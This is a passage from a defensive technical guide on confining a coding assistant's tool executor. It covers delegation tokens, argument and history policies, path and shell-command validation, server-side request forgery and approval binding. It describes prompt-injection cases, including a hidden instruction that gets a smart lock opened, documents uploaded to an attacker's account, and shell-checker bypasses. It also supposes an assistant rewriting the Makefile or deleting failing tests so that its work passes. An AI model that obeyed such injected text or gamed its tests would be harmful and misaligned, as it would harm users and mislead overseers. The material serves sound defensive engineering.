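The assistant doesn't have to contact the executor to do this. When the sub-agent makes a request, the executor recomputes the whole chain from `k`, compares the result with the signature, and checks that every restriction holds for the request:

```python
def mac(key, text):
    return hmac.new(key, text.encode(), hashlib.sha256).digest()

def narrow(token, restriction):
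    ident, restrictions, sig = token
    return ident, restrictions + [restriction], mac(sig, restriction)

def permits(token, root_key, request):
    ident, restrictions, sig = token
    expected = mac(root_key, ident)
    for r in restrictions:
        expected = mac(expected, r)
    return (hmac.compare_digest(expected, sig)
            and all(holds(r, request) for r in restrictions))
```

The function `holds`, which tests one restriction, has to return false for any restriction it doesn't recognize. Suppose the sub-agent is compromised and wants more than it received:

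| What the sub-agent does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Adds "lines 40 to 50 only" | The token is valid and permits less |
| Removes restriction 5 and keeps `s6` | The executor's chain ends in a different value, so it refuses |
| Changes restriction 6 to 18:00 | The new signature requires `s5`, which nobody can compute from `s6` |
| Adds "operation = push" | The chain is valid, but restriction 4 still demands `edit_file`, so no request can satisfy both |

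A changed token is valid only if it keeps all its old restrictions. Birgisson and colleagues credit complete security proofs for three versions of the scheme to López-Alt, who studied it formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (2013).

A restriction can also require proof from another service. In an example by Birgisson and colleagues, a forum gives a user access to stored data only if a separate login service confirms that he is "bob". The login service issues a second macaroon as proof, which the storage service can check without any relationship with the login service. The shop could require proof from an approval service before a push in the same way.

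Macaroons have several limits:

- They are bearer tokens. A sub-agent that can read its parent's memory can simply take `s3`, so the two should run under separate accounts. The signature can also serve as a secret key, so the sub-agent could tag its messages with a key derived from `s6` and never send the signature itself.
- Only the service that knows `k` can verify a token, because anyone with `k` could also write a new one. This also makes the token useless at any other server.
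- Narrowing is voluntary. A compromised assistant would pass on its whole token, though never more than that.
- No standard exists. Madden (2024) lists this among the reasons not to use them, and adds that few people like the library that serves as a substitute for one.

Delegation also creates a new kind of deputy when an agent takes orders from another agent with fewer rights. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on AIOS-AutoGen, where agents broadcast messages to each other. A third-party web-search agent carried a hidden instruction to ask for the front door to be opened before every search. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent did and obeyed the request.

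If Ines's assistant could send messages to Tom's, it might likewise ask for a push to `release`. Tom's assistant could handle that request with Ines's token instead of its own. But then the model would hold both tokens and have to choose the right one for each request, which Hardy's compiler couldn't do, and a prompt injection could make it use the wrong one. Starting a fresh sub-agent that holds only Ines's token would be safer.

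### Rules about the arguments of a call

Someone still has to decide which restrictions a session starts with. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of rules that each allow or forbid one tool under conditions on its arguments, for example "allow `send_slack_msg` when the recipient is alice". Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

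The right policy may depend on what the agent learns during the task. In one example, a user tells an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says. At the start, the agent needs only permission to find that email. The email contains a to-do list that includes summarizing recent messages on Slack, so the agent now needs three more tools. One of those messages contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require yet another tool. Both the legitimate and the hostile reasons for widening the policy arrive as text returned by a tool.

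Progent has a language model draft the policy from the user's request and propose changes as the task proceeds. A conventional program then compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. If *A(P)* is the set of all calls that *P* allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*,

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. Any other change needs approval, including one that drops a permission and adds a different one. The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, so it covers every possible argument and not just a sample. As a result, the permitted set can't grow without approval even if an injection has taken over the drafting model. The user's request, the first draft and the person or rule that approves changes all remain trusted.

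Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

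In these runs, Progent accepted every proposed widening automatically, to simulate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not apply, and the results reflect how well GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, drafted policies, which it did surprisingly well. On AgentDojo, the first draft with no later changes cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first draft and each widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were widenings, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

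In the shop, the drafting model and the solver would have to run on the executor's side and receive Ines's request through the launcher. Otherwise a compromised agent could describe a broader task than hers. One of Progent's two modes builds the check into the agent program, so it doesn't suit an untrusted agent process. The other runs as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, but it can't control tools built into the agent.

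### Rules about earlier calls

A rule such as "send this report once" applies to a series of calls, so a condition on a single call's arguments cannot express it. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for such rules. The part that makes the decisions is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code.

Their main example is an agent that should send the public part of a private report to Alice, at most once. The policy imposes these conditions on the sending operation:

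- The text must come from `Sanitize`, a trusted function that keeps only the approved fields.
- The recipient must be the address that a particular directory lookup returned.
- The text must carry the label "Public". Combining it with the private report would make the result "Confidential".
- Both the user's permissions and a separate limit set by the application must have a send left.

The agent process supplies only handles to stored results for the text and the address, and the core looks up each value and where it came from. This prevents the agent from sending the private report under the name of the public summary. The core deducts the send from the allowance before calling the mail tool and doesn't restore it after an error, since the message may have gone out anyway.

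When a policy limits how many times each permission can be used, widening one permission can block a legitimate task and allow a new mistake. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the policy lists these permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. An administrator now widens the first permission to cover either file. When the agent deletes A, the core uses up the first permission that fits, which is the widened one. Only the permission for A remains, so the agent can delete A again but can no longer delete B.

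Agenra can test whether a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. Of 51 revisions that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote, it certified all 21 that met this condition and none of the 30 that didn't. The revisions were not a sample of real maintenance work. A revision that passes the test can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails from one to two preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent send a second email.

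The proofs cover the core. They assume that the Python code translates the policy correctly, that the labels on each source and the directory are correct, and that `Sanitize` removes what it should. The API that keeps the agent from changing the policy relies on Python objects within one process and doesn't isolate arbitrary code, so in the shop the API would have to run inside the executor.

In small trials with live models, an unguarded Qwen model under fixed attacks sent the private report in 15 of 20 attempts. Agenra reduced this to zero, but so did a simple guard written by hand for the same task. Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks under attack, with or without a guard. Agenra's advantage over handwritten code is therefore in checking revisions, for which there is better evidence.

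### Rules about where data came from

Ji and colleagues propose a *mandatory access control* framework called SEAgent, in which central rules apply to every agent whatever the agent itself decides. Each tool has labels that say, for instance, whether it reads from outside the system, whether anyone has checked that content, and how much harm its actions could do. SEAgent draws a graph of who has passed information to whom and compares each new call with patterns in the rules. One rule, in words, reads:

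```text
Deny any path from a tool that returns unchecked outside content
to a tool that writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity.
```

A path may run through other agents, so a similar rule for unverified agents stops the search agent from opening the front door. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this in a single case study because they lacked a larger benchmark. If no rule matches a call, SEAgent allows it and Progent blocks it, so a forgotten rule can let a harmful call through in SEAgent or block legitimate work in Progent.

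On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent. The rule above makes this result less impressive, because it refuses a sensitive action after any contact with unchecked content, harmful or not. It is more important how much legitimate work SEAgent blocks, which Ji and colleagues measured on a different benchmark, API-Bank. There, SEAgent wrongly blocked no task that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of the longer ones (two cases). In both cases, the agent had first looked something up in Wikipedia.

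The rules work only if the tools are labeled correctly and behave as labeled. A language model drafted the labels, and people then corrected them. The weaker rules prompt the user instead of refusing a request, and one of the options is "always allow this pattern", so a tired user can create a permanent exception with one click.

The rule would keep a coding assistant from doing its job, which includes fixing code after reading documentation. If the shop's assistant read a library's documentation on the web, SEAgent would refuse every edit for the rest of that exchange.

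*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which separates the plan from the data and tracks individual values. As Ji and colleagues describe it, one model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone. A second, quarantined model processes text from outside but can't change the plan. Values carry tags about their origin and permitted recipients, which the policy can check before each call. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they describe data and don't grant the agent a right to an object. The user's request, the planning model and the value-tracking software must all be trustworthy.

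Even when an agent's plan is fixed, an attacker can still change the arguments. Ji and colleagues had a homeowner ask CaMeL to let his daughter into the house, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker had added a different ID to the message, and CaMeL granted access to the attacker. This looks more like a gap in the policy than a flaw in the planning, since the user had asked for an ID from a message that an outsider could write to. A rule like Agenra's, which requires the ID to come from a designated directory, would have caught the attack.

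Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues also implemented their report task on CaMeL's policy engine, with extra code to count sends and track approvals. Both versions gave the right answer in all 384 call sequences tested. The test didn't use CaMeL's planner, so it shows only that the engine can support such rules.

In a two-process design, rules about origin work only for values that stay on the trusted side, because the executor can't trust a compromised agent to report where text came from. Agenra's handles solve this for a report that moves unchanged between tools. They don't cover the new line for `src/cart.py`, which the model wrote after reading a test log, because no stored result corresponds to it. The executor can verify only that the session had already received the log. It can either treat every edit after that as suspect, as SEAgent would, or rely on rules about arguments and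 earlier calls.

### A policy for the web shop

The shop takes the second course. The notation below is illustrative:

```text
session s-4f2a    user ines    project /srv/shop    ends 18:00

forbid edit_file   when path is Makefile or under deploy/
allow  edit_file   when path is under the project
allow  run_tests   at most 100 times
allow  push        at most 5 times
                   when branch is fix-tests
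                   and the latest test run passed
                   and no edit has followed that run
refuse everything else
```

The `Makefile` is off limits because it defines what `make test` runs. The assistant could otherwise replace the tests with a command that always succeeds.

Suppose the tests passed at 14:05.

| Time | Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | `push` to `fix-tests` | Allow | The branch is right, the tests passed, and no edit has followed |
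| 14:07 | `edit_file` on `Makefile` | Refuse | The file is inside the project, but the forbidding rule comes first |
| 14:09 | `push` to `fix-tests`, after an edit to `src/cart.py` at 14:08 | Refuse | The tests passed on an older version of the code |

The first and last requests are identical, and only the session's history separates them.

The policy still permits a good deal of harm. The assistant could delete a failing test, run the rest and push. It could also add a back door to `src/cart.py` that no test detects. Forbidding changes to the tests would prevent the deletion, but sometimes the test itself is wrong. Shi and colleagues say that Progent's scope excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

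### Writing rules for open-ended tasks

The web shop is an easy case because it has three operations and one goal. But when a person tells an assistant to "deal with my inbox", neither that person nor an administrator can list the permitted calls in advance. If the policy is too tight, the assistant keeps failing until somebody loosens it, and a policy loose enough for any task permits most attacks.

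Experience at Tymshare supports this objection. Each new clause in the rule for opening files that let programs open more of them created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Agenra's designers also had trouble writing a policy, even for a task with only six tools. Their original policy required outgoing text to be public but didn't require it to come from `Sanitize`. It would have allowed five calls that models proposed in their trials, all of which the handwritten guard refused. They then added the `Sanitize` requirement, but the policy still allows text that an attacker wrote and the agent ran through `Sanitize`. Closing that gap requires another rule, on the input to `Sanitize`. The designers haven't studied how easily ordinary developers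 write such policies.

One solution is to grant rights per task. Ines's start command already opens a session for one job, so it can select a short policy for "repair tests" that expires when the task ends. No single policy then has to cover everything the assistant might do. This works for recurring jobs that somebody has prepared a policy for. For the inbox task, Ines would have to write the policy herself or pick a broad one.

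A model can write the policy for the user, as in Progent. The results on AgentDojo suggest that a model often does this well when the request is clear, and the solver prevents an injection from widening the draft unnoticed. But the solver only compares drafts, so it can't detect that the first one was already too permissive, which is more likely when the request is vague. Approvals also help only if people consider them carefully, and Claude Code's users accepted nearly every prompt. Asking people to approve 6% of policy changes should tire them more slowly than asking them to approve every call.

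A third way to write the policy is from logs. The administrator starts with a wider policy in a setting where mistakes do little harm, such as a copy of the shop with test data, and records which operations, paths and branches the assistant uses. The administrator then removes anything the assistant never used from the default policy. Progent's comparison can be used to confirm that the new policy is narrower, and Agenra's to check whether known tasks still work. None of these papers measures how well the approach performs. It can block rare but legitimate work, such as a yearly database repair, which a month of logs won't contain. An attack during the recording period would also look like normal use.

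These methods work best under a fixed limit on what they can permit. Progent sets one with "generic policies", which people write by hand and a drafted policy can't override. Agenra requires every call to satisfy the application's limits as well as the user's. In the shop, the administrator could forbid all test-repair tasks to change `deploy/` or push to any branch except `fix-tests`. The remaining permissions can then come from a template, a model or a log, and a poor choice can't permit more than the fixed limit allows.

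## How does the executor check the contents of a request?

The shop's policy lets Ines's session edit any file under the project except the `Makefile` and the contents of `deploy/`. A request contains only text, though, such as `src/cart.py`. Before the executor can apply the policy, it has to establish which file that text refers to, and it then has to change that file and no other. It can do this in seven steps:

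1. Limit the size of the message, and stop reading once the message exceeds the limit.
2. Parse the message once. Every later step uses the result and never goes back to the original bytes.
3. Check the result against a closed schema, which lists every permitted field with its type and range and rejects anything else.
4. Put each argument into one standard form, so that two spellings of the same thing become equal.
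5. Resolve each name to an object, for example a path to an open file or a host name to a network address.
6. Apply the policy to that object.
7. Act on that same object, without looking up its name again.

If sessions have keys, the executor checks the message's tag between steps 1 and 2. The order matters because each step relies on the ones before it:

| Change in the order | What can go wrong |
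|---|---|
| Parsing before limiting the size | One enormous or deeply nested message uses up the executor's memory |
| Policy before standard form | A rule against `Makefile` doesn't match `./Makefile` |
| Policy before resolving the name | A harmless-looking path turns out to be a link to the `Makefile` |
| Looking up the name again after the policy | Another program swaps the file in between |
| Acting before the policy | The refusal comes after the harm |

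OpenClaw's advisories include examples of most of these. Besides the path traversal and command injection cases, Zhang and colleagues count 20 advisories for requests to network addresses an attacker chooses and 17 for resource exhaustion, some caused by missing size limits. Another 15 involve symbolic links, and 10 a change between check and use.

Anthropic made the last mistake in the table with Claude Code, which read a project's settings at startup before asking the user whether to trust the folder. Those settings could name a command to run, so opening a stranger's repository was enough to run the stranger's command. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before parsing these settings. For the same reason, the shop's executor should not read any of its own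 settings from `/srv/shop`.

### Typed operations and shell commands

To delete `src/old_cart.py` with a typed operation, the assistant sends `delete_file` and a path, and the executor only has to identify the file. The equivalent shell command, `rm src/old_cart.py`, is a short program in the shell's language. Before running `rm`, the shell replaces variables with their values, runs any nested commands, expands wildcards and removes quotation marks. A check that compares the raw text with a list of forbidden patterns therefore examines the command before the shell has rewritten it.

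*GuardFall*, a survey of eleven open-source agents by the security vendor Adversa AI, found ten of them vulnerable. Some of the ten either didn't check the command text or relied on a container that users can switch off. The exception was Continue, whose guard splits a command into words much as the shell would, checks nested commands separately, and asks the user for approval when it finds a variable. It didn't automatically approve any of 21 disguised commands. But in the automatic mode of Continue's command-line version, 18 of 24 test commands ran or would have run, because that mode doesn't ask the user.

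Between 22 and 24 February 2026, OpenClaw separately fixed three bugs that let commands bypass its list of permitted commands. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) traces all three to the assumption that parsing a command's text is enough to determine what the command will do. In one case, OpenClaw's parser and the shell treated a line break inside quotation marks differently, so the parser missed a nested command.

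Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, measured the gap directly for eight production coding agents. He gave each command to the vendor's unmodified checker and, separately, to the Bash shell in an isolated container. A failure was a command that the checker allowed and whose actual effects broke the policy. Li found 17 separate causes, and the checker and the shell came apart in three places:

- The parser. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI share a parsing library that reads certain two-line inputs as one harmless command, while Bash runs two. The agents' deny rules never receive the second command.
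- The program's arguments. The checker and the shell agree on the command, but a program meant for inspecting files also has an option that writes one or starts another program. Every checker allowed some of these, from 9 to 47 out of 55.
- The sandbox. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, a command that matched an allow rule also ran without the read-only sandbox. Codex allowed 39 of the same 55 commands, although the sandbox would have prevented lasting changes to files in all 55.

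An executor should therefore never loosen the sandbox because it has approved a request.

These faults are common. Li counts 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval, 113 of them in OpenClaw.

A typed interface avoids the shell but is less flexible. In one line of shell, a developer can search for a word, count the matches and sort the counts, and models write such lines fluently. With typed operations, developers have to write and maintain a handler for each operation, and the assistant can do only what they anticipated. A general `run` operation with one text argument would restore the flexibility, but its schema would accept any shell command.

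Li proposes a compromise called ShellPlan. It accepts a strict subset of Bash and compiles each command once into a typed plan of programs, arguments and files. It checks the plan and starts the programs directly from it, so no shell parses the text again. It sends anything outside the subset to a person. Across ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without it. Most of the loss was among the smaller models.

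### Running a fixed program without a shell

The shop has to run `make test` whatever form its requests take. The executor's code should give the program's full path and pass the arguments as a list:

```python
subprocess.run(["/usr/bin/make", "-f", "Makefile", "test"],
               cwd=test_copy, env=CLEAN_ENV,
               shell=False, timeout=600)
```

When the arguments are passed as a list, the kernel starts `make` with exactly those arguments, and no shell interprets them. The fixed environment matters because many programs read options, or the names of other programs to run, from environment variables. Without `-f Makefile`, GNU `make` looks for files called `GNUmakefile` and `makefile` before it tries `Makefile`, so the shop's ban on editing `Makefile` wouldn't be enough if the assistant were ever allowed to create files.

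Arguments that come from the model need more care. Suppose the administrator adds a `search` operation that runs `grep` on a text the model chooses. Most Unix programs treat any argument that starts with a hyphen as an option, so a search text that starts with one can change what `grep` does. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes using this weakness to run programs of the firm's choice through three agent products, each with a single prompt. Disabling the shell does not prevent this attack. One of the products was vulnerable even though it had a separate handler for each tool, a design that Trail of Bits considers much better than a list of "safe" commands, because the handler put the model's search term directly into the argument list.

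The usual remedy is a double hyphen, which marks the end of the options:

```python
["/usr/bin/grep", "-rnF", "--", text, "src"]
```

Everything after `--` is plain data to `grep`, even if it starts with a hyphen.

The separator doesn't help when an ordinary argument is dangerous. The program `uniq`, which removes repeated lines, writes its output to a second file if the caller names one. Six of the eight agents Li tested allowed a command that used this feature under a read-only policy. ShellPlan therefore specifies which options and how many file names each of 20 common programs may be given. An early version without these specifications allowed 32 of the 55 commands, even though it parsed each command only once. Listing permitted forms also works better than listing known dangers. Mistral Vibe has hand-written guards for 15 programs, and 20 of the 55 commands got past them.

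Some programs also take instructions from files. Git can run helper programs named in a repository's `.git` directory. The shop's policy doesn't forbid edits to that directory, so a compromised agent could name a program in the settings there, and the executor would run it under its own account at the next `push`. ShellPlan compares a repository's settings with a list of harmless ones before starting Git, and refuses to write to Git's own files. The shop should add `.git/` to its forbidden paths. It would be safer still to keep Git's data outside `/srv/shop` and have the executor tell Git where to find it.

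### From a path to an open file

The file a path refers to depends on the state of the filesystem when the kernel resolves the path.

In a path, `..` means "the directory above", so `/srv/shop/../billing/data.csv` lies outside the project even though it begins with the project's path. A check that only compares the beginnings of paths would also wrongly accept `/srv/shop-old`, because it begins with `/srv/shop`. One of the six faults that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in OpenClaw's live code was of this type.

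It is simpler for the executor to refuse any path that contains `..` than to rewrite `a/../b` as `b`, and an honest agent can always write the path without `..`. The rewrite can point to the wrong file if `a` is a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another path, because Unix looks for `b` in the directory above the link's target. Neil (2025) points out in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* that Windows opens `b` even if `a` doesn't exist. The executor should also refuse empty paths, absolute paths and, on Windows, reserved device names such as `COM1`.

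Links are harder to deal with because the path's text gives no sign of them. The assistant can't create a link with `edit_file`, but a commit from elsewhere may contain one. Anthropic warns that a program has to resolve links before it validates a path, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead out of it. Resolving links first and then opening the file still leaves a gap:

| Moment | Executor | Another program |
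|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves `src/cart.py` and finds an ordinary file inside the project | |
| 2 | | Replaces the directory `src` with a link to a directory elsewhere |
| 3 | Opens `src/cart.py` by name and follows the new link | |

This is a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race. Checking again just before opening the file shortens the gap but doesn't close it. Ordinary code scanners rarely flag such faults. Of OpenClaw's 15 advisories on symbolic links, Semgrep Pro flagged none and CodeQL flagged three.

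The solution is to have the kernel check the path while it opens the file. The executor opens `/srv/shop` once, keeps the resulting descriptor, and looks up every path from there. Since version 5.6, Linux has had a system call for this, described in the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*:

```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_RDWR | O_NONBLOCK | O_CLOEXEC,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS
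             | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | RESOLVE_NO_XDEV
};
int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, project_fd, "src/cart.py",
                 &how, sizeof(how));
```

- `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any part of the path leads out of the starting directory.
- `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` makes it fail at any symbolic link.
- `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` excludes special links, found mostly in `/proc`, that can lead out of a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently excludes them too, but the manual recommends naming this flag because that may change.
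- `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` keeps the path from crossing into another mounted file system.

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` alone isn't enough for the shop, because a link from `docs/build.txt` to the `Makefile` stays inside the project but bypasses the rule that protects the `Makefile`. Once the executor excludes both links and `..`, a path's text matches the file's actual place in the project, so the policy can safely use the text. According to the manual, many people rely on symbolic links, so blocking them everywhere can break working systems. If a project needs links, the executor can get the opened file's actual location from the kernel and apply the policy to that.

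After opening the file, the executor should do everything through the descriptor. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* says never to use the path again, because the descriptor refers to the same file whatever happens to its name.

One remaining risk is a hard link, which gives a file a second, equally valid name that none of the flags above detects. ShellPlan opens the file, checks how many names it has, and refuses to write if there is more than one. The other risk is that tests with write access to `/srv/shop` let the assistant's code rewrite the `Makefile` directly, bypassing the restrictions on `edit_file`. The executor should therefore run the tests on a copy of the project.

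`openat2` exists only on Linux. Since version 1.24, Go has offered a portable equivalent called `os.Root`. Neil notes that it doesn't stop a path from crossing into another mounted file system and that it remains open to races when Go runs on JavaScript. According to Go's documentation, changing a file's permissions, owner or timestamps through `os.Root` on Unix is also open to a race. These functions are hard to get right even for experts. FreeBSD's first version of the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` check had a bug that made it effectively insecure, so the executor should use an existing function rather than a custom one.

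A slower kind of race occurs between two requests. The assistant reads `src/cart.py`, the model takes several seconds to respond, and the assistant then asks to replace line 42. If Ines has inserted a line in the meantime, the edit replaces the wrong one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies such gaps between an agent's tool calls and proposes, among other measures, merging the check and the action into one tool. For the shop, this would mean adding an `old_text` field to `edit_file`, so that the executor changes the line only if it still contains what the model read. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), all the measures in that paper together have so far reduced the rate of these flaws only from 12% to 8%.

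### Fetching a web address

The administrator might add a `fetch_docs` operation so that the assistant can read library documentation. The executor may be able to reach internal services that the agent process can't, such as a database's control page. If the executor fetches any address the model supplies, the agent can reach those services through it. This is a confused deputy problem known as server-side request forgery.

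As with a path, the destination of a web address can change between the check and the use, because the owner of a host name can point it at a new network address at any moment, as in DNS rebinding. A safe fetch goes like this:

1. Parse the address once. Require `https`, the standard port and a host name that exactly matches one on the list. Refuse addresses that contain a user name, because programs sometimes disagree about where the user name ends and the host begins.
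2. Look up the host name and check every network address that comes back. Refuse loopback, private and link-local addresses, in both the older and the newer format (IPv4 and IPv6). Many cloud providers offer a machine's own credentials at a link-local address.
3. Connect to an address that has passed the check, without looking up the name again. This is called *pinning*. The executor still uses the original name to verify the server's certificate.
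4. Don't follow redirects automatically. A permitted site can reply with a redirect to an internal address, so the executor has to take the new address through all the steps from the beginning. It should also limit the number of redirects.
5. Limit the size of the reply and the time it may take.

An executor can easily skip step 3 by accident. Many HTTP libraries accept only a name and look it up themselves, so they may get a different address from the one the executor checked. If the executor sends its traffic through a proxy that looks up names, the proxy has to do the checking and pinning.

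A request to a permitted destination can still do harm. Claude Cowork's network filter allowed traffic to Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. Hidden instructions in a file got Claude to upload the user's documents through that API to an attacker's account. The filter allowed the upload because the host name was on its list. Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as permitting every function reachable through it, and its proxy forwards only requests that carry the session's own token. For `fetch_docs`, the executor should allow only plain read requests to particular documentation sites. Even then, a URL can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site, so the list should include only sites whose operators the shop trusts.

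### When two programs read one message differently

Parser disagreement isn't limited to shell commands. It can occur wherever one program checks a message and another acts on it. Consider these arguments:

```json
{ "path": "src/cart.py", "path": "Makefile" }
```

Many JSON parsers keep the last value of a repeated field, and some keep the first. If a request gives the file path twice, first as `src/cart.py` and then as `Makefile`, a gateway that keeps the first value approves an edit to `src/cart.py`, and an executor behind it that keeps the last value edits the `Makefile`. Both programs should reject repeated fields. The gateway should also write a new message from the values it has checked instead of forwarding the original bytes, so that the executor receives only checked values.

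Unknown fields carry a similar risk. Suppose a newer version of the agent program can add `"dry_run": true` to an edit, meaning "report what would change, but change nothing". An older executor that ignores unknown fields would make the edit. Linux had this problem with the `openat` system call, which ignores unknown flags, so a program could request a protection and not get it. The newer `openat2` returns an error instead. It also accepts a longer request from a newer program, as long as the unknown fields are all zero, which means the program isn't using them.

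A strict schema makes upgrades less convenient, because the executor must be updated to accept a new field before any agent process may send it. The two programs can coordinate this through the version they negotiate when they connect. In the Model Context Protocol, the strict rule should apply to `arguments`, since the protocol allows extra entries in `_meta`.

### When the policy or the log is unavailable

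If the executor can't read its policy, it has no basis for allowing anything, so it should refuse every request. This is called *failing closed*. If a new policy doesn't load, the executor shouldn't keep using the last good one, because the new policy may withdraw a permission. The executor should also refuse a request if it can't write the log entry that comes before the action.

Failing closed needs testing with real faults. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes 32 test cases with faults such as a missing policy, an unwritable log or a malformed request. The system failed closed in 87.5% of them. At one point the figure dropped to 81.2%, but only because a code change had stopped one of the simulated faults from taking effect.

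Refusals can also hide bugs. In the same system, a bug caused an error whenever an agent used certain typed operations. The system turned each error into a refusal, so in the totals the broken operations looked like a stricter policy. An executor's tests should therefore include requests that must succeed, and unexpected errors should alert an administrator.

A log can also lose entries without reporting an error. When two programs wrote to that system's log at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight programs, 31.32% did. Locking the file, writing each record in one piece and flushing it to disk stopped the losses, but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The shop can avoid most of this problem by letting only one process write to its log.

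Failing closed lets a compromised agent stop all work by filling the disk with log entries. Limiting the number of requests per session and storing the log separately make this harder.

### One handler and three requests

The following pseudocode handles `edit_file` for existing files. The numbers refer to the seven steps.

```python
def handle_edit(conn, session):
    try:
        raw = read_message(conn, max_bytes=1_000_000)    # 1
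        verify_tag(session, raw)
        request = parse_json(raw, duplicates="reject")   # 2
        args = match_exactly(request, EDIT_SCHEMA)       # 3
        path = plain_relative_path(args.path)            # 4
        fd = open_beneath(session.project_fd, path)      # 5
        require(is_regular_file(fd) and link_count(fd) == 1)
        policy.require(session, "edit_file", path)       # 6
        entry = log.begin(session, request)
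    except Exception as problem:
        alert_if_unexpected(problem)
        return reply("deny")

    try:
        replace_lines(fd, args)                          # 7
        status = "done"
    except OSError:
        status = "failed"
    log.finish(entry, status)
    return reply("allow", status)
```

`open_beneath` stands for the `openat2` call with all four flags. It opens the file before the policy has approved the edit, so it must not use the option that empties a file on opening. If the handler also had to create files, it would open the parent directory in step 5 and create the file only after step 6.

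Ines's session now sends three requests that differ only in the path. In the third, `docs/build.txt` is a symbolic link to the `Makefile` that arrived with an earlier commit.

| Step | `src/cart.py` | `src/../Makefile` | `docs/build.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Size, parsing, schema | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4. Standard form | Pass | Refused, because the path contains `..` | Pass |
| 5. Open the file | An ordinary file with one name | | Refused, because the kernel finds a link |
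| 6. Policy | Allowed | | |
| 7. Edit | Line 42 replaced | | |

A rule that compared the raw text with `Makefile` would have allowed both refused requests. The second path at least looks suspicious, but nothing in the text of the third indicates a problem.

The handler treats errors in step 7 separately because a refusal means that nothing has changed. If the disk fills up during the edit, `src/cart.py` may be incomplete, so the executor has to report a failed edit rather than a refusal, and the assistant should read the file again before it tries anything else.

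## What keeps an approved request from being changed or reused?

One of the shop's tests needs sample orders in a shared test database, which the sandbox for `make test` can't reach. The administrator adds a `run_script` operation, which runs a project script with access to that database. The policy requires Ines to approve each run. The assistant writes `tests/load_orders.sh` and asks to run it. Ines reads the script and approves it, and a minute later the executor runs it.

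During that minute the assistant can edit the script, because the policy lets it edit files under `tests/`. If the executor has recorded only that Ines approved `tests/load_orders.sh`, it will run whatever the file contains by then. The arguments can also change if the agent process sends them again after the approval. The working directory can change too, and it determines which files the script's relative paths refer to.

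In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) examined whether the approval features of ten agent frameworks and tools let an action change after it was approved. They could measure this in eight. Three kept the approved action fixed, and a fourth did so unless someone could write to its stored sessions. The other four let the action change. LangGraph and Agno, for example, run whatever arguments are in the saved conversation when someone resumes it.

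### Tying the approval to exact bytes

European payment rules deal with a similar problem. The code that authorizes a remote payment is valid only for the amount and the payee that the payer saw. For a script, the executor has to fix more than two values:

1. It copies the project into a directory that only its own account can write to.
2. It writes a record of the action, with the operation, every argument, the working directory, the environment variables and a hash of each copied file.
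3. It computes one hash over that record, called the *digest*.
4. It stores the digest with the session and a new approval identifier, and shows Ines the stored action.
5. If Ines agrees, it records her decision and an expiry time ten minutes later.
6. When the assistant asks for the approved run, the executor computes the digest again from its own copy. In a single database transaction, it checks the approval and marks it as used.
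7. It runs the copy.

The transaction in step 6 could look like this:

```sql
UPDATE approvals
SET    state = 'used', used_at = :now
WHERE  id = :approval
  AND  state = 'approved'
  AND  session = :session
  AND  digest = :digest
  AND  expires_at > :now;
```

The executor continues to step 7 only if this statement changed exactly one row. If two copies of the request arrive at the same moment, only one of them will find the state `approved`. If the check and update were separate, both copies could pass the check before either marked the approval as used.

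The record in step 2 needs one fixed way of writing each value, or the same action could produce two digests. Kodathala and colleagues found a small case of this problem in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which writes decimal numbers the way Python does. A checker in another language would compute a different digest for three of the five numbers they tried. The mismatch causes a refusal, which is inconvenient but safe.

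Suppose the assistant now edits the script after Ines has approved it:

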